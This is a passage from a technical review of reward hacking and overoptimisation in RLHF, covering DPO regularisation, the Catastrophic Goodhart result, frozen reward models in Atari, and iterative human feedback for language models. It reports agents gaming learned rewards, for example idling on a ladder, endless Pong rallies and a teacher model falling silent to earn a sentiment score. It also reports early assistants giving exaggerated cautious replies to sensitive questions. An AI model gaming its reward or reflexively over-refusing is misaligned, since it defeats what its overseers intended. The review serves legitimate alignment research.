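Here *y* comes from the policy, *y*₀ from a fixed baseline policy, and 𝓛_D is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the labels. The baseline is needed because comparisons determine only differences in reward. The inner minimisation lowers the score of the policy's answers wherever the labels allow it, and η sets how much worse the fit to the labels may become. A policy therefore gains nothing from an answer whose high score the data do not support.

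Solving this directly would be impractical, but the problem simplifies. Under certain conditions, the maximum and the minimum can change places. For any fixed *r*, the best policy is then the π\* of the previous formula, and its penalised reward is β ln *Z*(*x*). What remains to minimise is

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\ln Z(x) - r(x,y_0)\right] + \mathcal{L}_D(r)$$

Replacing *r*(*x*, *y*₀) with its expression in terms of the policy cancels the two *Z* terms. Apart from a constant, the result is

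$$\mathcal{L}_{RPO} = \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln\pi(y_0\mid x)\right] + \mathcal{L}_{DPO}(\pi)$$

Liu and colleagues' method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), turns the pessimism into a supervised loss for imitating the baseline. They use the preferred answers in the comparisons as the baseline, rather than separately written demonstrations.

Their smallest example has three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The only label ranks *a* above *b*. The DPO loss is lowest when the probability of *b* is zero, no matter how the policy divides the rest between *a* and *c*. A policy that gives *a* and *c* half the time each is therefore optimal for DPO, but its average true reward is 0.5. The reference policy, which gives *a* and *b* 45% of the time each, averages 0.675. With the supervised term, the best policy always gives *a*.

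DPO already contains an implicit KL penalty, but its coefficient β only changes how strongly each comparison updates the policy, while the supervised term also changes the direction of the update.

#### The guarantee

Let *N* be the number of comparisons. With high probability, the true reward of the learned policy falls short of that of any competing policy π by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota + 4\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref})\right]}{4\sqrt N}$$

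where *R* is the largest possible reward, ι grows slowly with the complexity of the reward model, and *C* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the answers that π would give. The data need to cover only good policies, not every policy. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. In the theorem, η and β both shrink as 1/√*N*, so the weight of the supervised term falls as 1/*N* and imitation fades as labels accumulate, unlike in the Atari method.

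The proof assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that the reward model can represent the true reward. Exchanging the maximum and minimum also requires a condition close to convexity. Linear reward models satisfy it, but neural networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set.

The bound is also very loose for realistic reward scales. If *R* = 5, people choose the best answer over the worst 99.3% of the time. With *C* and ι set to 1 and the KL term set to zero, the bound drops below 5, the largest shortfall possible, only after about 30 million comparisons. The larger of the two datasets in Liu and colleagues' experiments has about 60,000 prompts. The theorem supports the form of the loss, but developers can't use it to predict how well a particular model will do.

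#### The measured effect

Liu and colleagues trained two models of around 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. GPT-4 judged all the results below.

| Measure | Model | Supervised start | DPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | Mistral | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| | Gemma | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Mistral | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% |
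| | Gemma | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| Win rate against DPO, 150 prompts | Mistral | 22.7% | – | 56% |
| | Gemma | 32.7% | – | 54% |

Preference training accounts for most of the improvement, and the supervised loss adds a little. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points, so neither 56% nor 54% is clearly above 50%, though the differences are all in the same direction.

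The researchers also tracked the probability of the preferred answers during training. It fell steadily under DPO but stayed notably higher with the supervised loss. They count the fall as a symptom of overoptimisation, the stage at which further gains on the reward model lower the true reward. But the supervised loss is designed to raise this probability, so the higher probability is weak evidence that the loss prevents reward hacking.

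#### Later tests

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the methods on Alpaca-7B. DPO improved the model, and adding the supervised loss to DPO improved it further. Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model did worse than either because it overoptimised severely. The paper also argues that DPO typically fails by overfitting to its training data, which is a different problem from exploiting a reward model. If so, the success of a supervised loss in DPO is weak evidence that it would restrain a policy trained against a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless includes the supervised loss among current remedies for reward hacking.

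A reference policy can also weaken corrections that people want. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, examined pairs in which the reference policy favours the answer that people rejected. DPO measures progress relative to the reference, so its training signal weakens once the policy favours the rejected answer less strongly than the reference does. Suppose the reference's log-probability for the preferred answer is 3 below that for the rejected one, and the policy has narrowed the gap to 1. With β = 1, DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.12, though the policy still favours the rejected answer. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73.

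About 45% of the pairs in one dataset were of this kind, even when the reference policy had already been trained on preferences. Yuan and colleagues ignore the reference on those pairs and keep it on the others, which gave an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO on two chat benchmarks. Staying near an imitator thus helps or hinders training depending on whether the imitator agrees with the labels.

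Studies that mix imitation with rewards based on a program's checks do not test learned rewards. In *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, the program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

### Fitting the reward model to demonstrations too

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, put the demonstrations into the reward model's training instead of the policy's loss. They observe that the usual sequence ignores what demonstrations reveal about people's preferences when it fits the reward. Their method, AIHF, alternates between improving the policy against the current reward model *R* and updating the reward model in the direction

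$$w\left[\nabla R(y_{demo}) - \nabla R(y_{policy})\right] + \left[1-\sigma\left(R(y^+)-R(y^-)\right)\right]\left[\nabla R(y^+)-\nabla R(y^-)\right]$$

The first half, weighted by *w*, raises the score of a demonstration and lowers the score of an answer that the current policy has just written. The second half is the usual correction from a preference label. If the policy starts to produce an answer that the reward model overrates, the next updates lower that answer's score. The reward model therefore keeps changing during training without new human labels. But like the automatic labels in Atari, this correction also penalizes answers that are better than the demonstrations.

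Li and colleagues analyse a simplified case with a fixed list of possible answers. The usual sequence in effect adds the reward implied by the demonstrations to the reward learned from preferences, while AIHF takes an average weighted by the amount of data. If 90 of 100 demonstrations give the first of two answers but only one of five comparisons prefers it, the usual sequence gives that answer 69% of the time and AIHF gives it 87% of the time, so a few unlucky labels distort AIHF's results less.

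Averaging is a drawback when the two sources agree. If the first answer also wins nine of ten comparisons, the usual sequence gives that answer 98.8% of the time, while AIHF gives it only 90% of the time. In this simplified case, AIHF is more robust to bad labels but gains less from good ones.

In the main small-scale experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned from 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 preference labels. The demonstrations were preferred answers from a comparison dataset, and a separate reward model scored the results. The table gives means and variation over three runs.

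| Method | 5,000 preferences | 10,000 preferences |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.47 ± 0.05 |
| DPO with supervised loss | 0.75 ± 0.04 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |
| Usual RLHF sequence | 0.71 ± 0.09 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| AIHF | 1.17 ± 0.16 | 1.19 ± 0.07 |

AIHF's lead over the usual sequence shrinks from 0.46 to 0.29 when the number of preferences doubles, as one would expect if demonstrations mainly make up for scarce preference labels. The simpler supervised loss improved DPO a great deal, but only to about the level of the usual sequence. All of these methods except DPO use demonstrations directly in training, and the usual sequence uses them at the start, so the experiment compares ways of combining demonstrations with preferences and doesn't test whether to combine them.

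With a 7-billion-parameter model, AIHF averaged 64.8% on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.2% for DPO and 59.5% for the supervised starting model. Li and colleagues also report that AIHF beat "the RLHF model", Zephyr-7b-beta, but Liu and colleagues describe Zephyr as a DPO model. The larger experiment therefore doesn't compare AIHF with ordinary RLHF.

Adding only the supervised loss to DPO gave an average of 64.3% at best, with the smallest of three weights, 0.0001. A weight of 0.01 gave 63.5%. As the weight approaches zero, the method becomes plain DPO, which scored 63.2%, so it is odd that the smallest weight gave the largest gain. Some of the improvement may be noise or come from other differences in training.

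The most direct test of reward hacking used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Li and colleagues trained reward models on 1,000 preferences and 1,000 demonstrations, then used each one to score reviews written by the policy trained with it. The scores from AIHF's reward model had nearly the same distribution as the classifier's, while those from the usual sequence matched poorly. AIHF's reward model therefore stayed more accurate on its own policy's output. However, the demonstrations were high-scoring reviews from a model trained on the classifier itself, so they were a good guide to the true reward. Demonstrations written by humans may be less reliable.

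### When rare errors are extreme

A KL penalty relies on answers with greatly inflated scores being so rare under the imitator that the penalty for producing them outweighs the gain in score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential in *t*.

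Suppose a policy behaves like the imitator except for a small fraction of the time, α, when it gives answers that score above *t*. If the imitator gives such answers with probability *q*, and *q* is much smaller than α, the KL divergence is roughly α ln(α/*q*). If α = 10/*t*, the average score rises by about 10 or more however large *t* is. With a heavy tail such as *q* = 1/*t*³, the divergence is about 0.15 at *t* = 1,000 and 0.002 at *t* = 100,000, so the policy can raise its average score with almost no penalty by exploiting larger errors less often. With a light tail such as *q* = e^(−*t*), the divergence stays at about 10, and the penalty restrains the policy.

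In the heavy-tailed case, the policy nearly always answers as the imitator would, so its true reward stays close to that of the imitator it started from, even though its average score can rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models for heavy tails and found little sign of them. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models, Starling 7B-alpha. Giving the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of that length, and a better search might find some with more extreme scores.

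Bounding the reward also prevents the problem, but it can leave a trading agent, for example, with no incentive to avoid very large losses. The proof shows only that the penalty permits the harmful policies, not that training would find them.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true reward if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of answer quality. But in earlier experiments by other researchers, true reward fell once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. This probably happened because the errors depended on quality, since the features that inflated an answer's score also made the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked so far.

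### Staying close to an uncertain imitator

The reference policy only approximates the people it copies. Suppose a trusted person would never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% because it has too little data to rule it out. A policy that also takes the action 0.1% of the time is at zero distance from the imitator but infinite distance from the person.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that reinforcement learning will steer a policy towards such gaps. Their proof concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour and gives more weight to explanations that take fewer bits to write as a program. One explanation is that the demonstrator behaves as observed until some event that has never happened before, and then starts maximising the reward. No past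 data contradict it. If this explanation takes 20 bits more than the plain one, the imitator gives it at least about a millionth as much weight. A policy can then start maximising the reward after the event with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats.

More demonstrations don't remove this loophole, because they can't show that a prediction about an event they don't contain is wrong. They only make simple unprecedented events scarcer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse, because only the actions that maximise the flawed reward would gain probability, even if the imitator were perfect.

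In their experiment, the language model Mixtral played both a teacher and a student, and the researchers trained the teacher with reinforcement learning. The reward was a classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They capped the teacher's KL divergence over a whole conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) at either 10 or 20.

With a cap of 20, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. Almost all of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because empty replies are easy to predict once they have started. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better than this one in 89% of comparisons, and better than the teacher with a cap of 10 in 85%.

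Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token. A cap of 20 on the total looks strict because it averages less than 0.08 per token, but longer conversations gave the teacher more time to stay silent after the initial divergence.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The proof relies on behaviour being simple because it maximises the reward, but silence was simple for a different reason. Cohen and colleagues also concede that their ideal imitator can't be built and that current models are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The sentiment score was a crude measure of good teaching, and a reward model fitted to people's judgements of the conversation might have given silence a low score.

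As a remedy, they propose an imitator that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each. The imitator assigns them 50% and 30%, and the remaining 20% of the time the agent asks a person what to do. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, a policy that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator.

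The opposite approach helped Wagenmaker and colleagues' robots, which improved more when the cloned policy gave extra probability to actions it was unsure about. Trying doubtful actions was useful there because the robots had a reliable signal of success. With a flawed reward model, the same actions give the policy more chances to exploit the model's errors. The cautious imitator would need less help over time, but nobody yet has a practical way to build one for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a group of ordinary models as a substitute where mistakes could be catastrophic.

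## What happens when the labels stop

Requiring a policy to stay close to an imitator leaves it less room to exploit its reward model but doesn't fix the reward model's mistakes, which new labels can correct. The main evidence that an agent needs a continuing supply of labels comes from two early experiments, one from 2017 and the other from the Atari study, in which researchers withheld them.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

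A reward model is trained on a few thousand comparisons, but it also scores behaviour that none of them cover. If researchers freeze the model, any errors in those scores remain. Reinforcement learning then trains the system towards high-scoring behaviour, whether or not the scores are correct.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several kinds of error, and two matter here. The milder kind is noise. Suppose the score of a piece of behaviour is its true reward *X* plus an independent random error *Z*, both normally distributed around zero. The expected true reward of behaviour with score *x̂* is then

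$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, behaviour that scores 4 has a true reward of 2 on average. The agent gains less than the reward model predicts, but a higher score still means better behaviour, so noise like this can't explain why the true reward eventually falls.

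A fall requires the reward model's errors to get worse as the policy moves away from the behaviour people labelled. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may score length itself, and a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will pass the point where extra length helps. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly explains that strong optimisation moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

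Sometimes a reward model still works after such a shift by luck. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes reward models fitted to an expert's play in simple grid worlds. Adding a second goal to one grid distorted the model's scores, but an agent trained on them still learned a good policy. In another variation, the learned reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, for a true reward of zero. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that its reward model is right.

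### Labels on early play only

Christiano and colleagues ran the first of the two experiments. In their usual Atari setup, the reward model received 5,500 synthetic labels spread through training. They compared this with a version in which it received 5,000 labels at the start and none afterwards, running each version three times per game. They made a similar comparison on simulated robots, with 700 labels and five runs.

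The agents with only early labels did poorly. In Pong, they sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the rallies repeated the same sequence indefinitely. The early labels probably explain this. The labelled clips came from an untrained policy, and random play in Pong loses by about 20.3 points on average in a game to 21, which means it wins only about one point in 31. The clips would have included many lost points and few won ones, so the reward model could learn that missing the ball is bad without learning much about how to beat the opponent.

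Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback during training rather than all at once beforehand. The experiment is good evidence that labels on random play don't prepare a reward model for skilled play. But it doesn't test what happens when labelling stops after the agent has become skilled.

### Reward models frozen after successful runs

Ibarz and colleagues came closer to that test. For each game, they took the reward model from their best run with the full 6,800 labels, froze it and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continued labelling, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier than one that starts untrained.

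In the three exploration games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents did much worse. They learned to exploit loopholes in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, most labels were uninformative ties.

The reward models trained on synthetic labels generally matched the game score well over 1,000 steps of play, but less well over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to this imprecise timing. Suppose taking a key is worth 1 point, and the reward model instead gives 0.1 for each of the ten steps before the agent reaches the key. The total is right in ordinary play, but an agent that stops just short of the key can collect 0.1 at every step indefinitely. With later rewards discounted by 1% per step, stopping is worth 0.1/0.01 = 10, compared with at most 1 for taking the key.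 The agent that stayed on the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge fits this pattern.

#### Whether the new agents had demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues say they trained the new agents "from scratch", but they don't say whether those agents received the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, agents make almost no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even when they train on the real score. If the new agents had none, poor exploration alone could explain their low scores.

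The way they failed suggests that they did have demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues describe scores that plummeted during training, so the scores must have been high at first. "From scratch" then probably means only that the policy network started untrained. If so, the demonstrations did not prevent the exploitation, even though the standard method keeps the imitation term at full weight throughout.

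### The effect of changing agents

In the frozen runs, the labels stopped and a new agent replaced the old one at the same time. The reward model had learned from comparisons of the original agent's play. A new agent explores differently and can reach situations that the original never did, so it might fail even if the original could have kept training safely without labels.

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained agents and reward models together on synthetic labels, then froze the reward models and used them to train new agents. In the Half Cheetah running task, they varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of labels the same, with ten runs for each training length and five new agents per run. Longer training improved the original agents but made the new agents worse.

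This may be because nearly all the labelled clips showed good running with the most practice, whereas with the least they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a beginner. However, they did not find the same effect in small grid worlds.

One of those grids had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the labels contained little information about the outer room, and the reward models sometimes gave very high scores to places there. Some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed these failures, though it hardly changed how well the original agents did. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, but Ibarz and colleagues used only one, which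 may have made their frozen models easier to exploit.

The change of agent, rather than the lack of new labels, may therefore explain part of the collapse in the three Atari games. A cleaner test would keep training the same agent after the labels stop, but Ibarz and colleagues report no such run. Their experiment does show that one agent can succeed with a reward model whose errors make another agent fail.

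### How fresh labels correct an exploit

When labelling continues, the program picks random pairs of clips from the agent's latest play. A pair can reveal an exploit only if one clip shows it and the other doesn't. If a share *p* of the clips shows the exploit, the probability of such a pair is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is about 2 pairs in 100 when *p* is 1% and about 48 in 100 when *p* is 40%.

The labelling rate determines how long this takes. On Ibarz and colleagues' schedule, the annotator labels about 50 pairs per round of 100,000 steps at the beginning of the main training loop and about 5 at the end. Late in training, an exploit that fills 1% of clips would be compared with other behaviour in about one labelled pair every ten rounds, or every million steps. An exploit that fills 40% of clips would be compared with other behaviour in two or three pairs every round. The correction therefore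 tends to come after the exploit has spread.

This fits what Ibarz and colleagues saw in some runs with continued labelling, where the game score dropped temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes. If an exploit appears in only two labelled pairs, one wrong label can leave it uncorrected, and the human annotators got 5% to 10% of labels wrong.

Human labels also arrived later. The program labelled clips after every round, but people labelled them about every 6 hours, or every 12 rounds. An exploit that emerged just after a labelling session could therefore spread for about 1.2 million steps before anyone judged it. At about two rounds an hour, the full 500 rounds take about ten days.

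#### What one label changes

Suppose the reward model scores a clip of the agent idling on the ladder 3 points higher than a clip of it walking towards the key. This implies a 95% chance that the annotator prefers idling. If a person prefers walking, their label pushes the two scores together with a gradient of 0.95. The synthetic annotator would record a tie, because the agent earns no points in the game in either clip, and a tie pushes the scores together with a gradient of only 0.45.

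In practice both corrections are weaker, with gradients falling to 0.44 and 0.20, because the reward model allows for 10% of answers being random, so a surprising label counts partly as a mistake. This allowance protects against careless annotators, but it also slows the correction of an exploit that the reward model scores highly.

#### Choosing better comparisons

Random pairs become less useful again once an exploit dominates. If 99% of clips show the agent idling, nearly every pair compares idling with idling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) avoids this by pairing the current policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. The table shows how many pairs in 100 would compare the exploit with other behaviour, assuming the reference policy never uses the exploit.

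| Share of the agent's behaviour that shows the exploit | Random pairs | Pairs with a reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 18 | 10 |
| 40% | 48 | 40 |
| 90% | 18 | 90 |
| 99% | 2 | 99 |

Random pairs are better at finding a rare exploit, but a reference policy is much better at correcting one that has taken over.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a hand-written reward function, such as average speed in a traffic simulation. Cars might maximise this reward by blocking the on-ramps. A network learns a correction to add to the reward. In each round, a policy trains on the corrected reward, an annotator compares its behaviour with the reference policy's, and the network trains again on all the labels collected so far.

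When a label contradicts the current reward, the network can either raise the score of the behaviour the annotator preferred or lower the score of the other. The method favours lowering, because most reward hacking comes from scores that are too high. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer labels. This shows that well-chosen comparisons can repair a reward that agents already exploit, but the labels were synthetic, so it doesn't show how well human annotators would do.

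### Whether this amounts to prevention

Ibarz and colleagues write that they "only found persistent reward hacking when the preference feedback was frozen", which they say suggests that keeping a person in the loop is "effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". "Persistent" matters here, because the temporary drops show that agents did exploit their reward models while labelling continued. Continued feedback ended the exploitation but didn't stop it from starting. A delay in correcting it is harmless in a video game, but could matter for a system that is acting in the world while it learns.

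With only three runs of each setup, the comparison could miss hacking. If hacking persisted in a third of all runs, there would still be a 30% chance that none of the three showed it. The study had more than 300 runs with continued labels across all its games and setups, so a failure that common would probably have occurred in some of them. But Ibarz and colleagues don't describe how they checked those runs for hacking, which can't be identified from a poor score alone.

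The labels were also unusually good, because nearly all of them were synthetic. The few runs with human labels are less reassuring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators penalised deaths, which the game's own reward does not, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the reward model sometimes made it worthwhile to miss the ball and get an easy hit on the restart.

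Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as disagreements between the annotator and the game, separate from their results on reward hacking. But if the game score is the true reward, the reward models rewarded behaviour that lowered it. People supplied labels throughout training, yet these faults were still in the reward models at the end, and more labels of the same kind would have reinforced them.

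Finally, the exploits in the frozen runs were easy to recognise. Any 1.7-second clip of an agent idling on a ladder shows it making no progress. Christiano and colleagues had told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into that situation, and Ibarz and colleagues used the same rule. This keeps judgements quick and consistent, but it hides any exploit whose bad effects come later. Even the endless Pong rally looks like competent play for 1.7 seconds, and an annotator would mark it down only if the clip beside it showed the agent winning a point.

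The case for continued feedback is therefore strong for Atari games with accurate labels and exploits visible at a glance. Even there, the difference was severe in only three of the nine games.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Ibarz and colleagues showed that the true reward can collapse, but did not measure how much optimisation a given reward model can withstand. Gao and colleagues measured this for language models. In place of a human, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label about 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

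They measured the distance *d* that the policy had moved as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true reward followed one formula for best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one, and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{bon}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{RL}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

In both methods, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it, but their values differ between the two. With reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the reward model got larger, while β fell smoothly, so larger reward models were harder to exploit. More labels helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the true reward achieved at a given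 distance.

Under the second formula, the true reward peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing them, so the table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4. The last column applies their extension to repeated feedback, which assumes that researchers train a new reward model on fresh labels at the start of each of *k* equal stages. The retraining adds β*d* ln *k* to the gain.

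| KL divergence | Distance *d* | Gain with one frozen reward model | Gain with four rounds of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 6.3 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 6.8 |
| 225 | 15.0 | −1.2 | 7.1 |

With a frozen reward model, all the progress is gone by a KL divergence of 148. With four rounds, the same distance brings a gain of 6.8. But the last column is a prediction that Gao and colleagues did not test. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The formula also implies that enough rounds would produce a gain of any size, so it must fail at some point, as they acknowledge. Fresh labels also would not remove the error that comes from noise.

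#### What later work changed

Overoptimisation does not require a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. However, a quadratic in *d*, the form of the best-of-*n* formula, fits about as well. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall more strongly than either equation.

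Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply a rule for the best achievable gain. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

Moving the policy further helps only until the KL divergence, *K*, reaches about ln *M*, where *M* is the number of labels. Ten times as many labels raise that limit by only ln 10, or about 2.3.

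Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on *M* by training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest of these models, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward and plain ln *M* explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which fits better. For the larger ones, the square root fitted significantly better when the labels were noiseless. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

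Collecting far more labels in advance is therefore a poor substitute for stopping early. But the theory assumes that researchers choose the pairs to label without information about the rewards. Continued feedback doesn't meet that condition, because each new batch comes from a policy that earlier labels have improved. Aouad and colleagues leave that case to future work.

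## Repeated rounds of feedback for language models

Gao and colleagues predicted large gains from retraining the reward model several times on fresh labels, but they did not test the prediction. Developers of language models already work this way. In each round, the current model answers a set of prompts and people compare the answers. The developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, then train the language model against it. The reward model stays frozen within a round, so an exploit can spread until the next round, when new labels can correct it.

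### From continuous labelling to batches

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues began with a method closer to the Atari one. They trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise texts. Annotators picked the best of four outputs and kept providing new labels while the policy trained. The researchers trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during it. For comparison, they trained other policies using only labels on the original model's outputs.

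For style, the timing of the labels made no difference. With 5,000 labels each, annotators preferred the policy with continued labels 50% of the time for cheerful text and 52% for vivid description. These policies stayed close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 6 to 10, so their outputs probably remained familiar to the reward model. For summaries, with 60,000 labels each, annotators preferred continued labelling 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts.)

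The researchers warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labels is expensive. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained with 60,000 labels beat the one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although extra labels should not make a policy worse. The advantage of continued labelling on summaries is about as large as that anomaly, so it is only moderate evidence, though it appears in both sets of texts.

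Continuous labelling was also hard to run. Labelling, reward training and reinforcement learning all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them stopped everything. By the time the labelling company detected a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommended batches: label the current policy's outputs, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and repeat. Corrections come more slowly than in the Atari setup, but there is time to check the labels.

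### Fresh labels or just more labels

Later rounds usually have more labels as well as newer ones, as in the Playhouse's tower-building test. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separated the effect of newer labels from that of more labels, using real annotators. At Anthropic, they updated a 52-billion-parameter model roughly weekly. Each week, crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose between pairs of replies. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and trained new policies rather than continuing the previous week's.

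They wanted fresh labels because of an earlier test, in which they split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. The researchers blamed a shortage of labelled high-scoring answers, which only a well-trained policy produces often.

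In the controlled experiment, two policies each learned from about 44,000 comparisons of replies, with all other settings the same. The first policy's data came mostly from early models. The second's came in equal parts from early models, early models with a reward model selecting their best replies, and policies already trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy with the mixed data. This is the best evidence from real people that the source of the labelled replies matters and not just their number, although it covers only helpfulness and one training run for each dataset.

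Imitation did little to restrain these policies. The researchers did not fine-tune the model on human-written answers, and they set the KL penalty's coefficient to only 0.001. Divergences were usually below 100, so the penalty usually lowered the score by less than 0.1. When two replies' scores differ by 0.1, a person has a 52.5% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one. The researchers thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

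Even with fresh labels, the reward models' predictions did not match the crowdworkers' actual preferences, although the weekly policies improved a great deal by the crowdworkers' ratings. Some faults also came from the task the crowdworkers were given. Many early policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, such as a recommendation to seek therapy. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers had chosen the *more harmful* of two replies, so the labels showed what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply would look like, and more labels of that kind would not have helped. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and the researchers planned to ask for the best reply in future.

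Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly rounds of human feedback on a larger scale, with over 1.4 million comparisons and five successive versions of the chat model. Meta's researchers considered it important to collect labels on the latest version before training the next, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike those it has seen. They did not compare using fresh labels with keeping the reward model frozen, so the report does not show how much the fresh labels helped.

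They also had to keep the model from losing skills it had already learned. For most versions, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers trained the model to imitate it. They trained the third version only on answers from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming verse. The researchers report that adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem, but they give no figures.

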